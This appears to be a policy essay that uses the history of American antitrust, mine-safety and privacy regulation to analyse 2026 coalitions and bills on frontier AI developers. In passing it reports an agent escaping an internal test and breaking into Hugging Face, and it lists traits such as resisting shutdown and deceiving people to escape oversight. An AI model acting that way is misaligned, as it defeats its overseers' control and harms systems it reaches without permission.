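In the late nineteenth century Americans used "trust" for any combination of large firms that seemed to threaten competition. Thirteen states had passed laws against such combinations before Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890, and 39 states eventually had them. The laws were popular. The Texas legislature passed its first one unanimously in 1889, and a second in 1903 with only two votes against. Historians still disagree about whether farmers, small businesses or general public anger did most to get them passed.

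*Competitive Effects of State Antitrust Laws* (Schaller, 2025) tests whether these laws worked, using newly digitised census records of manufacturing from 1850 to 1940. The paper compares changes in states that had passed a law with changes over the same years in states that had not. For example, if the number of factories grew by 30% in states with a law and by 20% in states without one, the estimated effect would be about 10 percentage points.

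The number of factories rose by about 10% after a state passed a law, but the evidence on ownership suggests that this was mostly because existing firms expanded, not because the laws brought in new competitors. Profits and employment did not change. Workers' share of income fell by about 4%, and by about 7% in industries with trusts, whereas more competition should have raised it. Schaller concludes that dominant firms kept their market power. The fall in workers' share is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because new machinery can also lower that share and patenting rose at the same time, but the unchanged profits fit the conclusion.

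Most of the state laws banned competitors from agreeing to fix prices but did not stop them from merging. States did enforce these laws. Standard Oil faced 24 state actions, and Texas collected $1.6 million, about $57 million in today's money, from one of the company's affiliates. Yet Schaller found no systematic evidence that tougher statutes or more enforcement produced better results.

The federal government at first did little to enforce the Sherman Act. Congress gave no money for enforcement until 1903, and in 1904 the Justice Department listed two professional staff for the work. The Supreme Court also ruled in 1895 that the act did not cover manufacturing. Investors seem to have feared state law more than federal law. According to research by Werner Troesken that Schaller cites, the share prices of trusts fell when states enforced their laws and rose after members of Congress proposed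 federal ones. The trusts may have hoped that a weak national law would replace stronger state ones.

### Safety in mines and factories

Fishback (2006), in *The Irony of Reform*, asked whether large employers subverted the safety laws that American states passed between 1869 and 1930. If large employers resisted the laws, states where they operated should have passed fewer rules, passed them later and spent less on inspection. If they instead supported rules that were more expensive for their smaller rivals, those states should have passed more rules, sooner, and spent more on enforcing them.

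In coal mining, large employers resisted safety regulation. States with larger mines tended to have slightly fewer safety rules, but this result is statistically weak. The evidence on inspection is stronger. When the average mine had about 36 more workers, states spent 64 cents less per miner on inspection, in 1967 dollars, and many states spent only one or two dollars per miner at the time. Larger mines may be cheaper to inspect per worker, which could explain some of the gap. But reformers wanted bigger budgets, and other studies found that bigger budgets were associated with fewer accidents.

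Mine owners also influenced who enforced the rules, and against whom. In 1908 West Virginia appointed a mine owner, John Laing, as its chief mine inspector, and he later ran an association of coal companies. Inspectors could not fine anyone themselves and had to persuade a prosecutor and then a court. Of 489 prosecutions in Pennsylvania between 1908 and 1911, 392 were of mine workers and 27 were of superintendents. Ohio had a new mining law that was supposed to have strong penalties, but fines under it came to $400 in 1911. Some rules saved lives, but the three that measurably reduced accidents all worked at least partly by controlling what miners did, for instance by banning them from riding on coal cars.

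Factory laws, by contrast, came earlier in states with larger factories. A typical difference in factory size raised a state's chance of creating factory inspectors in any given year by about a quarter. Reformers may have imposed the laws on large firms, or large firms may have used them to impose costs on small ones. Either way, enforcement was weak. When the Triangle Shirtwaist fire killed 146 garment workers in New York in 1911, the city had 47 building inspectors for 50,000 buildings, and many workers reported that someone had illegally locked a door to the stairs. New York State then passed stricter laws and quadrupled its spending on labour matters. But in 1916 the New York Times reported that only 246 of the 3,711 factories found breaking new stairway rules had since complied, and that the state had begun two prosecutions.

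Workers' compensation laws changed what employers paid. Before these laws, an injured worker had to prove in court that the employer had been negligent, and often lost because a colleague had caused the accident or the worker had supposedly accepted the risk. In the 1910s most states made employers pay for any injury at work, whoever was at fault, up to about two-thirds of lost wages. Fishback reports that before the laws, fewer than half of families received compensation when their main earner was hurt or killed, and afterward all of them did.

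Large employers supported these laws because they preferred a predictable insurance bill to the risk of a huge jury award. They also recovered some of the cost by paying non-union workers less. *Lifting the Curse of Dimensionality* (Fishback, Holmes and Allen, 2008) suggests that many labour laws of the period passed when leading employers joined workers and reformers in supporting them. Proposals for state health insurance and unemployment insurance, which many large employers actively opposed, failed.

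Fishback thinks coal owners resisted more successfully than manufacturers partly because coal laws covered a single industry whose owners already had associations. Factory laws covered many industries, which made it harder to organise opposition. Laws on frontier AI developers resemble the coal laws in this respect.

### Partners who want a rule for different reasons

The economist Bruce Yandle named this kind of alliance in a 1983 article, "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close that day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers stood to profit by helping those politicians.

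Laws that "protected" women workers may be an example. From the late nineteenth century, most American states limited women's working hours, banned them from night shifts or restricted the weights they could lift, without doing the same for men. Middle-class reformers said these laws guarded women's health, and many believed it. *Protection for Whom?* (Doepke, Foerster and colleagues, 2025) argues that the laws won majority support mainly because men wanted less competition for jobs.

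Their argument depends on how a household earned its living. Suppose a factory worker earned $10 a week and a limit on women's work raised his wage to $11. If his wife had no paid job, the household gained a dollar. If she earned $6 in a factory and the law cut her pay to $4, the couple's income fell from $16 to $15, and he had reason to oppose the law. Unskilled men who competed with women and had no working wife therefore gained, and most other households lost.

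Doepke and colleagues estimate that the households that gained from these laws were a majority of voters from about 1910 to 1960, roughly the period when the laws were in force. States tended to adopt the laws when such households were more numerous, and the strength of unions and the spread of women's suffrage explained little beyond that. The laws left out farm workers and household servants, even though men rarely competed with women for work as servants. These exclusions make little sense if the aim was to protect all women's health.

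Their mathematical model assumes that the laws only made women less productive, so it can't show whether voters also cared about health. The case for the job-competition motive depends on the timing of the laws, the differences between states and the exemptions. This evidence is good for the laws on hours and working conditions but less clear for minimum wages. Unions may have supported minimum wages for women in the hope of later winning them for men, as eventually happened.

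A mixed coalition can still produce a good rule. If a large employer supports a safety law because it will hurt smaller rivals, the law may make workers at those rivals safer. But partners who support the same law may disagree about its details, and the partner with money at stake usually follows the details more closely. For example, large mine operators dominated the committee that produced Colorado's 1913 mining law, which largely codified their existing practices.

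### How the threat of a vote moved California

Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, spent about $3 million on a data privacy measure proposed for California's 2018 ballot. It would have let Californians find out what data companies held about them, stop companies from selling it, and sue companies that broke the rules. More than 600,000 people signed the petition for it. Google, Facebook, AT&T, Comcast and Verizon each gave $200,000 to the campaign against it.

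Mactaggart offered to withdraw the measure if the legislature passed a similar law by June 28, the last day California allowed him to withdraw it. Legislators rewrote a stalled bill, both houses passed it with no votes against, and the governor signed it on June 28. An earlier version, which covered only internet providers, had failed to pass the year before.

Delay normally helps a bill's opponents, but here it worked against them, because Mactaggart's measure would go to the voters if legislators did nothing. Companies could no longer change the measure, but they could bargain over the wording of a bill. Legislators had their own reason to act, because they generally can't amend a law passed by California voters unless the law itself allows it.

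Suppose the companies expected the measure to cost them $500 million a year and gave it a 60% chance of passing. Its expected cost would be $300 million a year, not counting campaign spending. They would do better to accept any statute that cost less than that, even one they would have fought without the measure. These figures are made up, but the same reasoning explains why companies that had resisted privacy laws did not try to stop this one.

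The threat produced a law weaker than the measure. People could sue only over certain data breaches, and the attorney general had to enforce everything else. Companies then lobbied for amendments before the law took effect in 2020. That year Mactaggart returned with a second measure, Proposition 24, which 56% of voters approved. It created a privacy agency with its own budget and allowed legislators to amend the law only in ways that furthered its purpose. Ballot measures depend on a sponsor who can pay to collect signatures, so rich people as well as popular movements can use them.

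### Why some rules held

Many of the rules that failed had too few people to enforce them. The government had almost no staff to enforce the Sherman Act for over a decade, and mine inspection worked better where states spent more on it. But funding alone was not enough. Schaller found no clear benefit from tougher antitrust enforcement, and studies of factory inspection found no significant effect on deaths. Inspectors also needed the power to impose penalties, which mine inspectors lacked.

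Clear duties also helped, but they provoked resistance because firms had less room to evade them. Under workers' compensation, an employer had to pay a known share of wages for any injury, so most disputes were about how badly the worker was hurt. The Iowa railroad law was just as clear, and the railroads fought it until the legislature repealed it.

Rules also needed someone to defend them after public attention moved on. The Grange shrank within two years of its greatest victories, but the railroads' business customers, who paid freight bills every month, kept pressing the federal commission for decades. Where no such group existed, legal obstacles to repeal, such as the Illinois constitution or Proposition 24's limits on amendment, could partly take its place.

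Another reading is that rules lasted when firms wanted them. Workers' compensation, the Illinois railroad law and perhaps the Interstate Commerce Act fit this reading. In Washington State, employers pressed for a factory inspection law in 1903 because a certificate that a workplace was safe would help them defeat injured workers in court. On this view, which is close to Stigler's, firms decided what went into the laws that popular movements prompted.

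Marc Law explains why industry support alone can't prove that a rule was made to serve the industry. A rule that fixes a real problem can help both some producers and the public, and nearly every rule helps some firms at the expense of others. The view that these rules served the industry also doesn't explain why coal owners fought safety rules, why railroads sued over the Granger laws, or why the federal commission later held railroad rates down.

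What happens to a law after it passes is a better sign of whether it binds firms than who supported it. Coal owners who couldn't stop a safety law kept its inspection budget small. By that test, the budget and independence of New York's planned AI office will matter more than whether developers welcomed the law.

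## Who wants rules for frontier developers, and can they work together?

Federal railroad regulation outlived the farmers' movement partly because freight customers kept pressing for it. Rules for frontier AI developers have no equally obvious defenders, but many groups with other concerns want something done about AI. In March 2026 unions, evangelical leaders, parents' groups and AI safety campaigners endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles. The coalition wrote it at a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to a Future of Life Institute press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). Its backers include Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser.

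### The groups and their demands

The table matches groups with the demands they seem to care about most. The matching is partly a matter of judgement, because everyone who endorsed the declaration endorsed all 33 principles.

| Group | Examples | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| People worried about catastrophe or loss of control | Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, PauseAI | Outside review before development, a working off-switch, no superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe |
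| Parents and child-safety groups | Parents RISE!, Heat Initiative | Safety tests for chatbots, no products that exploit children's emotions, criminal penalties for executives |
| Unions and creative workers | AFL-CIO Tech Institute, American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA | A share of the gains, a democratic say in how AI changes work |
| Consumer and antitrust groups | Public Citizen, Tech Oversight Project | Legal liability for harm, no monopolies, no bailouts |
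| Religious and populist conservatives | Institute for Family Studies, Congress of Christian Leaders, Bannon | Protection of family and faith, no legal personhood for AI |
| Progressives | Senator Bernie Sanders, Representative Greg Casar | A pause, a new federal department, a ban on superintelligence |
| National-security hawks | Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler | Government review of models before release, tighter limits on China's access to AI |

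Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities at most mental tasks.

A law on frontier developers would meet only some of these demands. California's law deals only with catastrophes, so it offers nothing to parents whose child died by suicide after talking to a chatbot. These parents want companies to test chatbots before release, as drug makers test drugs. A union that wants to protect jobs also gains little from a published safety framework. Only seven of the declaration's 33 principles are under its heading on keeping humans in charge of AI.

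Antitrust campaigners want to change the industry's structure. Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing, and proposes that chip makers, cloud providers and model developers be independent of one another. A safety law would leave the same companies in place and might entrench them.

The groups disagree most about China. In September 2026 Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly, the Future of Life Institute's conference in Washington. Sanders hoped Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut off the exchange of chips and knowledge with China and expel Chinese nationals from American AI labs, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). A treaty would require the two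 countries to inspect each other's work, which is hard to combine with Bannon's policy. None of the declaration's 33 principles mentions China, which probably made it easier for both men to support the movement.

Hawks find partners in both parties most easily. Lau and colleagues report that the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. But these limits restrict chip makers and their Chinese customers rather than American developers, who may gain from them because their Chinese competitors would have less computing power.

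### The split within the industry

Some frontier developers support binding rules. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 while other major companies opposed it, as Tran describes. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were all calling for more government oversight, which put them at odds with Trump. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI said they wanted to slow development so that people could keep the technology under control.

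A company can hold that view sincerely and also have a commercial reason for it. If a developer spends three extra months testing each model, it will lose customers to a rival that doesn't, unless the law makes the rival test too. A rule requiring every developer to spend the same three months removes that disadvantage. It may also suit companies that already run such tests, since only their rivals would have to change.

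Views differ within companies as well. A researcher on OpenAI's safety team and a software engineer at Google DeepMind publicly backed Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, although the engineer said he was not speaking for his employer. OpenAI favours a much looser approach, and has described gradually raising the limits on AI's intelligence as safety techniques improve, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

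Other companies and investors want a single light national standard, or only voluntary standards. The best-known statement of this view is a 2023 manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. Arnold and Toner (2024) point out in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* that the manifesto lists "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "social responsibility" under the heading "The Enemy". People on this side give three main reasons.

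The most common objection is rivalry with China. Johnson told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". This is a serious objection to a pause in the United States alone, since Chinese developers could use the time to catch up, but a weak one to incident reports or audits, which take staff time but don't stop anyone from training a model. Supporters of a pause accept part of the argument, which is why they also want a deal with China. Casar said that some people in the industry oppose a mandatory American pause unless there is such a deal.

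Companies also object to the cost of complying with different laws in different states. That cost is probably small so far, because the three state laws are similar, but it will grow if states diverge, as Illinois has begun to do with its audits. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who wants federal rules, has used the prospect of differing state laws to bargain with the industry, asking whether it would rather have one regulator or fifty.

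The remaining reason is suspicion that rules favour the biggest companies. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) describes how leading developers supported extensive model evaluations, which opponents then called regulatory capture. In California, smaller companies and academics who favour open-source AI (models that anyone can download and change) opposed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Most kept opposing it after its sponsors made substantial concessions. The concessions may not have addressed their concerns, or these opponents may have objected to any binding rule.

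Companies that buy AI can view regulation differently from companies that sell it. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reports, liability rules and government power to halt the release of catastrophically risky models. That fits Olson's idea that an industry has less influence over questions that affect the rest of the economy.

### From voluntary standards to a ban

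Members of Congress have proposed rules that vary widely in strictness. The table lists six, from mildest to strictest, with each sponsor's party (R for Republican, D for Democrat and I for independent). The details come from bill summaries, including the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

| Proposal | Main provisions | Sponsors |
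|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Voluntary standards for protecting models from theft and using AI in cyber defence | Harrigan (R), Whitesides (D) |
| FRONTIER Act | Safety assessments, incident reports and independent audits, with emergency orders against imminent catastrophe | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to shut systems down, and the government can order them to | Lieu (D), Moran (R) |
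| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency reviews powerful models before release | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | No models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist | Khanna (D) |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | Sanders (I), Casar (D), Khanna (D) |

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Its supporters and critics both think it could make progress much faster, and people worried about loss of control fear that humans could no longer check each step.

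The American AI Security Act, which has sponsors from both parties, would go further than any American law now in force. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model before its first release. The agency would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. In general, a company could release the model only after acting on the agency's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. But it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, so an agency without enough staff would let models through by default.

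The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to train and, if an operator offers them to others, earned that operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Defying an emergency shutdown order could cost a company $20 million a day. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill might not have applied to that breach, because it covers systems offered to other people and incidents outside structured testing, whereas the agent escaped from an internal test and used an unreleased model.

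Bipartisan sponsorship of a bill doesn't show that either party will vote for it. The FRONTIER Act, with 11 co-sponsors from both parties, has more support than most bills, but a House majority takes 218 votes. The clearest evidence of agreement is in what members rule out. At a conference in October, Lieu and Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, both supported a kill switch and said that slowing AI development was not an option, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Two weeks earlier, 77% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll wanted companies to slow down or stop. The parties therefore agree on milder measures than most of the public chose when polled.

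### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders announced this bill on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23 with Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. According to the sponsors' September 23 press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the ban covers AI that exceeds human performance in most domains, or that could destroy humanity or take away its power. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, also includes systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Today's best models are much closer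 to doing that than to exceeding people at most things, so the wording could decide whether the permanent ban would already apply.

The pause would apply to models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in state laws. Companies could not train or adjust such models, except to remove dangerous abilities or disable them, and could not release unpublished ones, according to Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno*. After the pause, they would have to submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before developing models and get its approval before releasing them.

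The pause has no fixed end date and would last at least until the department was fully staffed. Under this bill, developers could not resume work until Congress had paid for their regulator, so they would have reason to lobby for its funding. That would reverse the usual incentive, which led coal owners who disliked safety laws to keep the inspectors' budgets small. Opponents of AI would have reason to resist the funding, since an unfunded department would prolong the pause.

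Decision-makers who recklessly broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Other staff could face a ten-year ban from the industry, with exemptions for whistleblowers. A company could lose its authorisation to operate, and the government could confiscate its assets and intellectual property. The sponsors call this a "corporate death penalty".

Critics have concentrated on a further provision. Nobody could develop, own, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits:

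- automating or greatly accelerating AI research
- gaining unauthorised access to secure systems
- resisting shutdown
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- modifying or improving itself
- deceiving people to escape their oversight

Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that the bill would outlaw models already in use. The sponsors' press release supports this, describing current models as able to hack into computers and automate AI research. Sanders and Casar might answer that they want to stop those abilities, and that companies could keep their models by removing them. But the ability to find security flaws is hard to separate from the ability to write good software, and regulators would need reliable tests for both. The bill also doesn't define "recursive self-improvement," although Casar told reporters that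 the bill targets it.

Even groups that fear superintelligence were divided. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary". His organisation had endorsed the Pro-Human declaration, which would prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for it. The Sanders bill has no such conditions for lifting the ban.

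The bill will lapse when this Congress ends, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027. He and Casar said it should be a top priority for Democrats if they won Congress, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Democrats won Congress in November, but the bill would also need Trump's signature, and he told the United Nations in September that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence". Because he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake, he has also ordered the government to replace the phrase "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

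### A caucus with members from both parties

On November 19, 2026, George Whitesides (a California Democrat), Moran and Don Beyer (a Virginia Democrat) launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group of members that can't pass or block bills. It will endorse bills that already have support from both parties, draft others, and bring in developers and experts to brief members after a serious AI incident, according to *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026). It also gives a role to members who don't sit on the committees that handle AI bills.

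Seven of the 26 founding members of the new AI safety caucus are Republicans. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, calls this notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. Including the three co-chairs, Republicans hold 8 of 29 places, and three of those eight represent Utah. The Republican group is small and may partly reflect Utah politics or personal ties among its members.

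The caucus includes Casar, who wants the ban, and Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the FRONTIER Act. Whitesides calls the choice between doing nothing and banning AI a false one, which places the group between the two. Its members can probably agree on reporting duties and a kill switch. Because the caucus plans to endorse existing bipartisan bills, it is unlikely to support Casar's ban unless Republicans sign on.

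### Should the alliance be broad or narrow?

Campaigners for AI rules have disagreed for years about how many of these groups to bring together. In August 2024, Arnold and Toner argued for a broad coalition. They described a feud between "doomers", who feared that AI could end humanity, and "ethicists", who cared about harms already happening, such as surveillance and the poor working conditions of people who label data. Ethicists suspected that talk of extinction helped companies distract people from those harms. Many doomers thought present harms were trivial by comparison. Arnold and Toner argued that industry lobbyists were gaining the advantage in Washington while the two camps quarrelled.

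Arnold and Toner wanted the two camps to support policies each would want for its own reasons. Their list included independent audits, a public system for tracking incidents, disclosure of training data and test results, clearer liability and more experts in government. An incident system could record both a hiring tool that rejects disabled applicants and an AI agent that escapes from its test environment, so both camps could support it without agreeing on what is most dangerous.

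Leicht argued in December 2024 that alliances had harmed safety advocates. Advocates mainly wanted the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose models, but when the whole Act was in danger they had to defend all of it, including provisions that right-wing parties and industry disliked. In California, SAG-AFTRA's support for SB 1047 made it easier for opponents to portray the bill as an attempt to slow AI to protect jobs. Leicht also thought that laws against future dangers impose burdens immediately but bring benefits much later, so they unite opponents before they win over anyone else. He favored building expert government bodies first and pushing for binding rules once the risks were more tangible.

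Some people who fear superintelligence have another objection. They think that only drastic measures, such as an international pause, would help, and that politicians will take those measures only if they understand why AI could escape human control. Supporters who join because of chatbots or data centres may settle for rules on those.

Adding a demand to a bill helps it pass only if the demand brings in more votes than it drives away. In a hypothetical legislature of 100 members, 40 would vote for a law that requires safety tests. Adding protections for children wins 15 more votes and loses 2, so the bill passes with 53. Adding a halt to new data centres then wins 5 and loses 12, which leaves 46, and the bill fails. A broad alliance that asks for one thing avoids this problem, because its members can support the same bill for different reasons without adding their own demands.

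California gives both sides some evidence. SB 1047 would have required independent audits and held developers liable for harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for alternatives, and their advice shaped SB 53. Tran describes the new bill as a compromise between camps. It addressed catastrophic risk for those who feared disaster, protected whistleblowers, and supported public computing for those who wanted faster progress. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had opposed SB 1047, praised it. SB 53 became law without the earlier bill's audits and liability. People who fear dilution can point to those losses, but they can't show that the broader alliance caused them, since the governor had already rejected the stricter bill.

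Leicht's forecasts have had mixed results. He expected the opposition to be more effective against the next California or federal safety bill. California then passed SB 53, and New York and Illinois followed, though all three laws were modest. His advice to wait for tangible risks looks better, because several members of Congress cited the Hugging Face breach in support of new rules. But Lieu and Moran had a bill ready within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, so somebody had probably done much of the work beforehand. Leicht said his argument would be less persuasive if dangerous abilities arrived suddenly.

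The Pro-Human movement shows that a very broad alliance can agree on principles and still disagree on a bill. Its members filled a ballroom and put Sanders and Bannon on one stage. Eight days later, the Sanders bill turned one of the movement's principles into detailed legislation, and the Alliance for Secure AI, which had signed the declaration, would not endorse it. A bill has to address China, penalties and the conditions for ending a ban, all of which a statement of principles can leave out.

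Some evidence also supports the fear that safety will become one party's cause. After Democrats won both houses in November, Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic author, was rewriting the bill and considering whether to advance it without Obernolte. The reason was that Democrats, with a comfortable House majority, needed fewer partners there, and it had little to do with unions or progressives joining a coalition. But a bill that passes the House on Democratic votes alone would probably fail in the Senate or be vetoed.

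Casar has since moved towards a narrower demand. In an interview released on November 11, he proposed a "skinny bill" that would restrict only recursive self-improvement, and thought it might win some Republicans. Provisions from several other Democrats range from a duty to report unsafe cases, in Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, to Khanna's planned prohibition. Days before the interview, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. People worried about jobs, monopoly or loss of control could all support a limit on recursive self-improvement without agreeing about anything else. But the bill would have to define how much help from AI is too much, when developers already use it in their daily work.

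## How does the division of AI's gains and costs affect support for rules?

The unions in the Pro-Human coalition want a share of AI's gains, and support for a technology can depend heavily on who gets a share. Suppose 100 people vote on whether to allow a technology. Twenty of them would gain 10 each and the other 80 would lose 1 each. The group would gain 120 overall (200 minus 80) but would vote the technology down by 80 to 20. Suppose instead that the 20 winners agree to pay each loser 1.5. The payments total 120, which leaves the winners with 80, or 4 each, and every loser ends up 0.5 ahead, so all 100 have a reason to vote yes.

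The example assumes that people know which group they are in. If nobody knew, each voter would have a 20% chance of gaining 10 and an 80% chance of losing 1, for an average gain of 1.2. Most might vote yes, and those who turned out to be among the 80 losers would later regret it. Opposition to a technology can therefore grow as people find out who bears the costs, even if the costs stay the same.

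It also assumes that money can make up for every loss. Money can roughly make up for a higher electricity bill, but less so for a lost career, and not for the mass deaths that California's law is meant to prevent.

### Why losers may not wait to be paid

Compensation usually comes after the harm. In the example, each loser gives up 1 for certain in return for a promise of 1.5. If the loser thinks the chance of being paid is p, the promise is worth 1.5p, so the deal is worth accepting only if p is above two-thirds. Someone who puts the chance at one half would do better to block the technology now, even though everyone would gain if the winners kept their word. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would like falls through because one side can't bind itself to carry out its part.

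The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson used this idea to explain why European elites gave poorer men the vote. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) describes a rich minority that faces a threat of revolution. The rich could calm the unrest by promising to tax themselves and pay the poor. But people can't keep up an uprising for long, and the poor know that the rich will have little reason to keep paying once it ends. Extending the vote makes the promise believable because it lets the poor set taxes even after the threat of revolt has passed.

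Historical evidence supports part of this account. In a later study with Suresh Naidu and Pascual Restrepo, *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, Acemoglu and Robinson found that countries collected more tax after becoming democracies, but found no robust effect on inequality. Voters may not use their power to redistribute, or may spend the extra revenue on something else.

Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning also applies to AI, although they weren't writing about it. People who expect to lose from AI have the most leverage while developers still need their land, their labour and their legislators' goodwill. If AI takes over much of their work, their threat to strike will weaken, and the industry will by then have more money to spend on politics, as in Callander's race between legislators and a growing industry. People who expect this have reason to demand limits now, including limits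 they would give up if they were sure of being paid later. Americans' low trust in AI executives and in the government's handling of AI suggests that many would put p well below two-thirds, although the polls didn't ask about compensation.

### Jobs

The best-known evidence that AI may already be leaving some people without work comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. The paper found no widespread job losses. Employment in the sample rose about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

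Between 2022 and 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would have had 110 young workers in 2026 for every 100 in 2022. They had 89, which is the 19% gap the study is known for. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came mostly from firms hiring fewer of them rather than from more of them leaving, and it was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do a task for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mainly use AI to help them do the task themselves.

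Economists disagree about what caused the gap. Critics at Google blamed higher interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. But they don't claim to have shown that AI caused it. Some of the gap predates ChatGPT, it shrinks when they control for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain.

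Even if AI explains the whole gap, it would be hard to build a political movement on losses like these. Suppose a firm would have hired ten graduates and now hires eight. Two people have missed out on a job, but no rejected applicant can tell whether they are one of them. Workers who are laid off, by contrast, know who they are, know one another and may have a union. Young people are also less likely to vote, and the Fox News poll of May 2026 found them less likely than older voters to call AI regulation urgent.

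### Wealth

When AI raises share prices, the gains go mostly to people who already own shares. The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of directly held shares, and the poorer half own about 1%. If AI added $1 trillion to the value of those shares, the 13 million households in the richest tenth would gain an average of about $65,000, and the 66 million in the poorer half about $150. Counting shares held through pension plans would narrow the difference somewhat.

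Some people also fear that taxpayers will have to cover the losses if the AI investment boom ends badly. On October 29, 2026, House progressives introduced a resolution opposing any bailout of AI companies, according to the newsletter HR NEWS (2026). No company had a bailout request pending in Congress, so the resolution rejected that cost in advance.

### Electricity bills

Electricity is the cost of AI that most households can see. The price of a kilowatt-hour rose 39% in five years and more than 6% in the last year, faster than prices in general, according to WXXI News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026). Data centres, which house the computers that companies use to train and run AI models, explain only part of the increase, since fuel prices and grid repairs also affect bills. But the consulting firm ICF estimates that growing demand could raise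 monthly bills by 15% to 40% by 2030, as WPXI's *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* reports.

Households can end up paying part of the cost of powering a data centre because of how utilities charge. The policy brief *Leveraging Large Load Flexibility to Facilitate Access to Power While Protecting Customers* explains that utilities typically build enough capacity to serve every customer at all times and spread the cost among them. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $500 million a year, which it divides according to use, and a new data centre uses a fifth of its power. If the centre needs new equipment costing $100 million a year, the total rises to $600 million, of which the centre pays $120 million and everyone else pays $480 million, down from $500 million. If the equipment costs $300 million a year, the total rises to $800 million, of which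 the centre pays $160 million and everyone else pays $640 million, 28% more than before.

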